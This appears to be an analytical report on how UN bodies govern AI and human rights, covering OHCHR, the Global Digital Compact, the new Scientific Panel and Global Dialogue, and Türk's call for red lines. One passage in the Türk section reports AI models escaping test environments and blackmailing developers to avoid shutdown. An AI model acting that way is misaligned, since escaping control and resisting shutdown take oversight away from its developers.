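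The Advisory Body suggested that OHCHR contribute to the policy dialogue on "human rights accountability", take part in the standards exchange and lend staff to the AI office. But the bodies it named to help lead that office's steering committee were UNESCO and the UN agencies for telecommunications and for trade and development, so OHCHR could have joined only as one of the "other relevant" entities. None of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations proposed a role for the Council itself.

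The Compact mentions a human rights advisory service, though states weakened the wording during negotiations. CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available* reports that the first draft proposed a UN Digital Human Rights Advisory Service. According to Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available*, states would "support" the Secretary-General's call for the service in the first revision, but in the second they would only "take note" of OHCHR's efforts, including the creation of the service "within existing resources".

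The UN's *Objective 3.2* reproduces the final version, in which countries "acknowledge" OHCHR's efforts to give advice through such a service. The service must work on request, "within existing mandate and with voluntary resources", so OHCHR gets no new powers and the money has to come from governments and others who choose to donate.

The service exists on a small scale. OHCHR planned to offer pilot advice on a narrow range of subjects in 2025 and to expand in 2026 if it could raise the funds. The one milestone the UN lists as complete is a side event that OHCHR held with the United Kingdom and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online. In the policing example, an interior ministry could ask the service to review the software before signing the contract, but it would not ask if it expected an unwelcome answer.

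### How far the criticism holds

In July 2024, civil society groups complained in a joint letter, published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2024), that states had weakened their support for the service. They feared that without it, OHCHR's extensive work on technology would "gather dust on the shelf". The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, also notes that states scaled back OHCHR's role during the negotiations.

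States changed the wording from supporting a new service to acknowledging existing efforts, and they made the service's funding voluntary. All five texts include human rights language, but only two give OHCHR a specific role.

Critics also object to the substance of the commitments. Global Partners Digital found that parts of the Compact's first draft had too few conditions to ensure respect for human rights. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, civil society groups wanted the Compact to apply the principles of legality, legitimacy, necessity and proportionality to mass surveillance by states. Under these principles, surveillance must have a clear basis in law and a proper aim, and go no further than that aim requires.

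The omission matters in the policing example because a resident could use the principle of proportionality to argue that the police should not score a whole city when they could investigate particular suspects. The Compact's general commitment to human rights law indirectly includes these principles, because courts and UN experts already use them to interpret the right to privacy. But an official who read only the Compact might not learn of them. The UNESCO Recommendation is better on this point because it names proportionality as a principle.

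Some of the human rights language is more than repetition, though. The call to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law gives campaigners a specific demand to make of governments. The Assembly's language has also been useful to the Council, which took very similar wording from an earlier Assembly resolution for its own 2025 text.

The Council had already asked OHCHR for this kind of advice in resolution 53/29, which also weakens the case for giving OHCHR a larger formal role. A request from the Assembly would have carried more political weight, because it would have come from the whole UN membership. But OHCHR needed staff and money more than another mandate, and the Compact left it to find donors.

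## Overlapping mandates and the dispute over who leads

UN bodies that work on the same subject can duplicate each other's work or issue guidance so incompatible that a government cannot follow one body without going against another. They can also become rivals when states take a subject to whichever forum suits them. In the UN's work on AI, duplication is common, but guidance that conflicts in this way is hard to find. Rivalry has become more open since 2025, though it mostly concerns control over AI and access to it, and seldom the Council itself.

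### OHCHR's 2024 mapping report

In 2024 OHCHR completed a map of the UN human rights system's work on digital technology, which the Council had requested in resolution 53/29. OHCHR counted at least 135 reports by special procedures that discuss digitalisation, and found more material than it could properly assess. The World Federation of United Nations Associations reprints the map in its *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025), a booklet for students who simulate Council sessions.

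OHCHR warned that poor coordination among so many bodies could lead to overlap and sometimes to "tensions between outcomes". More resolutions on AI could also duplicate work and stretch already thin resources. OHCHR named two further gaps when it presented its mapping report to the Council, according to Geneva Centre's *Presentation of OHCHR’s Mapping Report on Human Rights* (2024). States and companies had no clear way to request detailed advice. Documents were also dispersed across several databases with limited search functions, so a ministry drafting an AI law might never find the UN report that answers its question.

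OHCHR suggested regular briefings on new technology and a coordination group for the special procedures. It also wrote that the Council "could take a leading role" in getting human rights considered in fields such as trade, intellectual property and cybercrime. The role it described was to host panels and meetings with people who work in those fields, not to direct their work.

The finding of a coordination gap mainly concerned the human rights system, but the debate on the map showed that the overlap extends beyond it. UNESCO told the Council about its guidelines for governing digital platforms, a subject on which OHCHR also gives advice. Delegations also differed in emphasis. South Korea, speaking for 52 states, wanted governments to apply human rights safeguards better, while China, speaking for another group, stressed fairness and financial and technical support for developing countries.

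The Council's diplomats were unsure of its role. The Human Rights Council co-facilitators (2024), who were leading informal discussions, asked in an outline for a meeting that July what the Council was already doing about AI and what more it needed to do.

### Duplication between Geneva and New York

The clearest duplication is between the Council and the UN General Assembly's Third Committee. In December 2023, five months after the Council adopted resolution 53/29, the Assembly adopted resolution 78/213, *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies*, a Third Committee text on much the same subject. The Assembly took up the subject again at its eightieth session, in resolution 80/215.

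The 2023 resolutions of the Council and the General Assembly both call for human rights impact assessments, human oversight and legal responsibility for harm caused by AI. The Assembly's resolution also deals at length with encryption, spyware and internet shutdowns, which the Council covers partly in separate resolutions. A small delegation that wants to influence all of these texts has to negotiate in both Geneva and New York.

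The repetition has some value, though. Only 47 states vote in the Council, so a government outside it can more easily say that it never agreed to a Council text than to a resolution of the whole Assembly. Useful wording also spreads from one text to another. The call in resolution 78/213 to stop using AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law reappeared in resolution 78/265 three months later and in the Council's 2025 text, so a campaigner can now show that states accepted the idea in three settings.

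### Whether the guidance conflicts

OHCHR's map gives an example of how guidance could conflict. A short UN recommendation to regulate social media may omit the human rights risks of doing so. A government might then criminalise false posts, and UN experts on free expression have often criticised such laws. The problem is mostly that the recommendation is too short, and a few more sentences could fix it.

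Facial recognition is a harder case. In resolution 78/213, the General Assembly tells governments to refrain from unacceptable uses of AI "unless and until" adequate safeguards are in place. The Council's Working Group on Business and Human Rights wants real-time remote facial recognition banned. A police force that set up independent oversight before using this technology could argue that it had met the Assembly's condition, but the Working Group would still object.

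Police could comply with both positions by not using facial recognition, since no UN text requires governments to use it. One position is stricter than the other, but they don't contradict each other. They also differ in authority, since states adopted the General Assembly's position and independent experts wrote the other. In practice, a government that wants to use the cameras will cite the Assembly.

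### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created both bodies in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Their work excludes military AI.

The Panel's 40 members serve for three years. They assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and produce one summary report a year and optional shorter briefs. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe how often a type of system makes errors, for example, but is not supposed to tell governments to ban it. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees cannot serve, which rules out OHCHR's specialists. The Panel updates the Assembly up to twice a year and presents its annual report at the Dialogue.

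The Dialogue brings governments and others together for up to two days a year. IISD's *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance* dates its formal launch to 25 September 2025. The first full meeting took place in Geneva in July 2026, alongside a summit run by the UN's telecommunications agency, and the Panel issued a preliminary report the same month. The Dialogue's stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides. Human rights are one of its seven themes, and transparency, accountability and human oversight together form another.

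The Panel and the Dialogue have no formal link to OHCHR or the Council, and resolution 79/325 mentions neither OHCHR nor the Council. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support the Panel and the Dialogue with capacities from across the UN system, so OHCHR can help, but no one is required to ask it. The Council cited both processes in resolution 63/15, but that resolution doesn't create any obligation for them either.

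Civil society groups had asked for much more. ECNL and Global Partners Digital's submission, *Consultation on the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue*, proposed a Panel of 50 to 100 members and a Dialogue based on human rights law. During the negotiations, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) criticised the draft for lacking clear links to OHCHR, the Universal Periodic Review and the special procedures. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), an alliance of more than 20 organisations, made the case again two months before the Geneva meeting. The table compares their main requests with the resolution.

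| Request | Who asked | What resolution 79/325 provides |
|---|---|---|
| The Panel writes guidelines for human rights impact assessments | ECNL and Global Partners Digital | Non-prescriptive summaries of research |
| OHCHR sits on an advisory council for each body | ECNL and Global Partners Digital | No advisory council |
| The Dialogue promotes use of the Universal Periodic Review and treaty bodies | ECNL and Global Partners Digital | No mention of either |
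| Human rights and gender equality are a standing agenda item | Global Digital Rights Coalition | Human rights are a listed theme, but the co-chairs choose the main topics |
| The Dialogue recommends which uses of AI to prohibit | Global Digital Rights Coalition | Discussion, then a summary by the co-chairs |

Some of these requests would themselves have caused duplication. UNESCO already has an impact assessment for AI, and OHCHR advises on human rights due diligence, so guidelines from the Panel would have added a third source. The case for giving OHCHR a seat is stronger, because it would have required few resources and given someone the job of telling the new bodies what the human rights system had already done.

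According to Global Partners Digital, the G77 (a large group of developing countries) and China said they could not support the draft as it stood in June 2025. They wanted member states to have the leading role and the new institutions to help developing countries shape their own AI policies.

States can still change the arrangement. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Compact. The Assembly may also decide at that review whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. The Council will discuss AI in June 2027, before the session that will hold the review, which gives the Council's supporters a chance to press for a formal link.

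### The Second Committee vote

In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian-introduced draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's press release, the draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development and also covers support for the Panel and the Dialogue. The committee can only recommend the text to the full Assembly, which makes the final decision.

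Russia said the draft created no duplicate processes. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told Russian media that AI should not be a monopoly of chosen states or companies, according to the state media article *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (Aleshin, 2026). Cuba said that developing countries needed a meaningful part in creating AI and setting its rules.

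The European Union objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN digital process before the substantive discussions had begun. The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

States outside the West were also divided. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. Paraguay voted against.

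This episode is the strongest evidence of rivalry. A state that wants to discuss AI as a matter of development has good reason to prefer the Second Committee, where every UN member votes and human rights are not the main business. Russia had a further reason, because it has had no seat on the Council since the Assembly suspended it in 2022. That doesn't prove Russia wanted to avoid human rights scrutiny, and the Committee is a natural place for a text on development. But the two sides argued over who shapes the Assembly's own processes, and none of the reasons reported for either side concerned human rights or the Council.

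### Türk's case for human rights as the main test

Volker Türk made the most ambitious case for human rights in a speech to the Council on 7 September 2026 and an open letter a week later. He argued that advanced AI endangers basic rights, that companies cannot be trusted to set their own limits, and that no country can govern the technology alone. He concluded that governments should agree on red lines and judge AI primarily by its impact on human rights.

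Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that Türk listed the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security as at risk from AI. As a rough test, he said in the speech that AI is "too powerful" when it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that both have precedents. In July, OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and reached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

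Human rights lawyers have no special expertise in such problems. The right to life, for example, doesn't help an engineer judge whether a test environment is secure. But in his letter, Türk asks governments to verify what AI systems can do and to make companies report serious incidents, and both jobs need technical staff. This suggests a division of work in which human rights standards would define the harm to prevent and engineers would work out how to prevent it, much as a court in a medical negligence case relies on doctors. This is a good answer, but OHCHR and the Council would then depend on technical bodies for the facts.

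Human rights advocates also stress different dangers. In its May submission, the Global Digital Rights Coalition urged the Dialogue to move beyond a narrow focus on "AI safety" and start from harms people already suffer, such as exploitation in data work. Türk warned of existential risks in his letter but also addressed existing harms, including disinformation.

Türk called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that companies take the time they need to put safeguards in place, with outside evaluation of models and more cooperation between companies and between governments. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed. Türk welcomed the proposal but also wanted laws, including mandatory human rights due diligence. Companies often argue that safety rules slow innovation, and Türk answered that nobody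 should have to give up rights for the sake of progress. His answer works well against a company that wants to skip a safety test, but is less convincing when a rule delays a useful medicine, because both the rule and the medicine serve the right to health.

Türk also wanted the United States and China to align their rules, so that competition between them does not become a race to the bottom. He addressed his call for red lines to the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains, and said that his office would also deal with companies directly. His case for a human rights standard therefore doesn't depend on the Council being the body that agrees it, even if, as a sceptic could argue, the Council's limited membership, uncontested elections and political quarrels make it a poor place to align the two countries' rules.

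The last step, making human rights the primary test, is the most open to dispute. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 delegations spoke about AI in the Assembly's September debate, up from five delegations four years earlier. More delegations raised AI than raised human rights. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that AI governance must be attentive to developing countries and prevent a new divide. For a government without data centres or trained engineers, the main problem with AI may be its people's lack of access to it.

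Türk could reply that access is itself a human rights question because it involves the rights to health, education and the benefits of science. States took a similar view in resolution 78/213, which links support for developing countries' infrastructure to the full enjoyment of human rights. But recognizing a right to education does not provide computing power, and the Council has no fund to pay for it. Donors might also attach human rights conditions to the technology they share. Some recipients would see these conditions as protection for their people, while others would see them as another obstacle.

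### Budget cuts and the absence of the United States

The UN's shortage of money has already hit OHCHR hard, and it makes duplicated work harder to afford. The General Assembly's new bodies have little more financial security, because resolution 79/325 only asks the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and invites governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. OHCHR's advisory service also depends on donations. Donors therefore have considerable influence over which parts of the UN's AI work go ahead, whatever the mandates provide.

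The United States has pulled back from several of these bodies. In February 2025 President Trump ordered an end to American participation in the Council, and that July the government announced that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. It has also opposed the Assembly's work on AI. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against approving the Panel's members in February 2026, according to AP (2026). Two American academics are still on the Panel, as Newsday noted, because members serve in a personal capacity.

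The Assembly has a practical advantage over the Council and UNESCO because the United States still votes there, even if only to object. China's second consecutive term on the Council ends in December 2026. From January 2027, neither China nor the United States, the two countries Türk most wants to align their rules, will have a vote in the Council.
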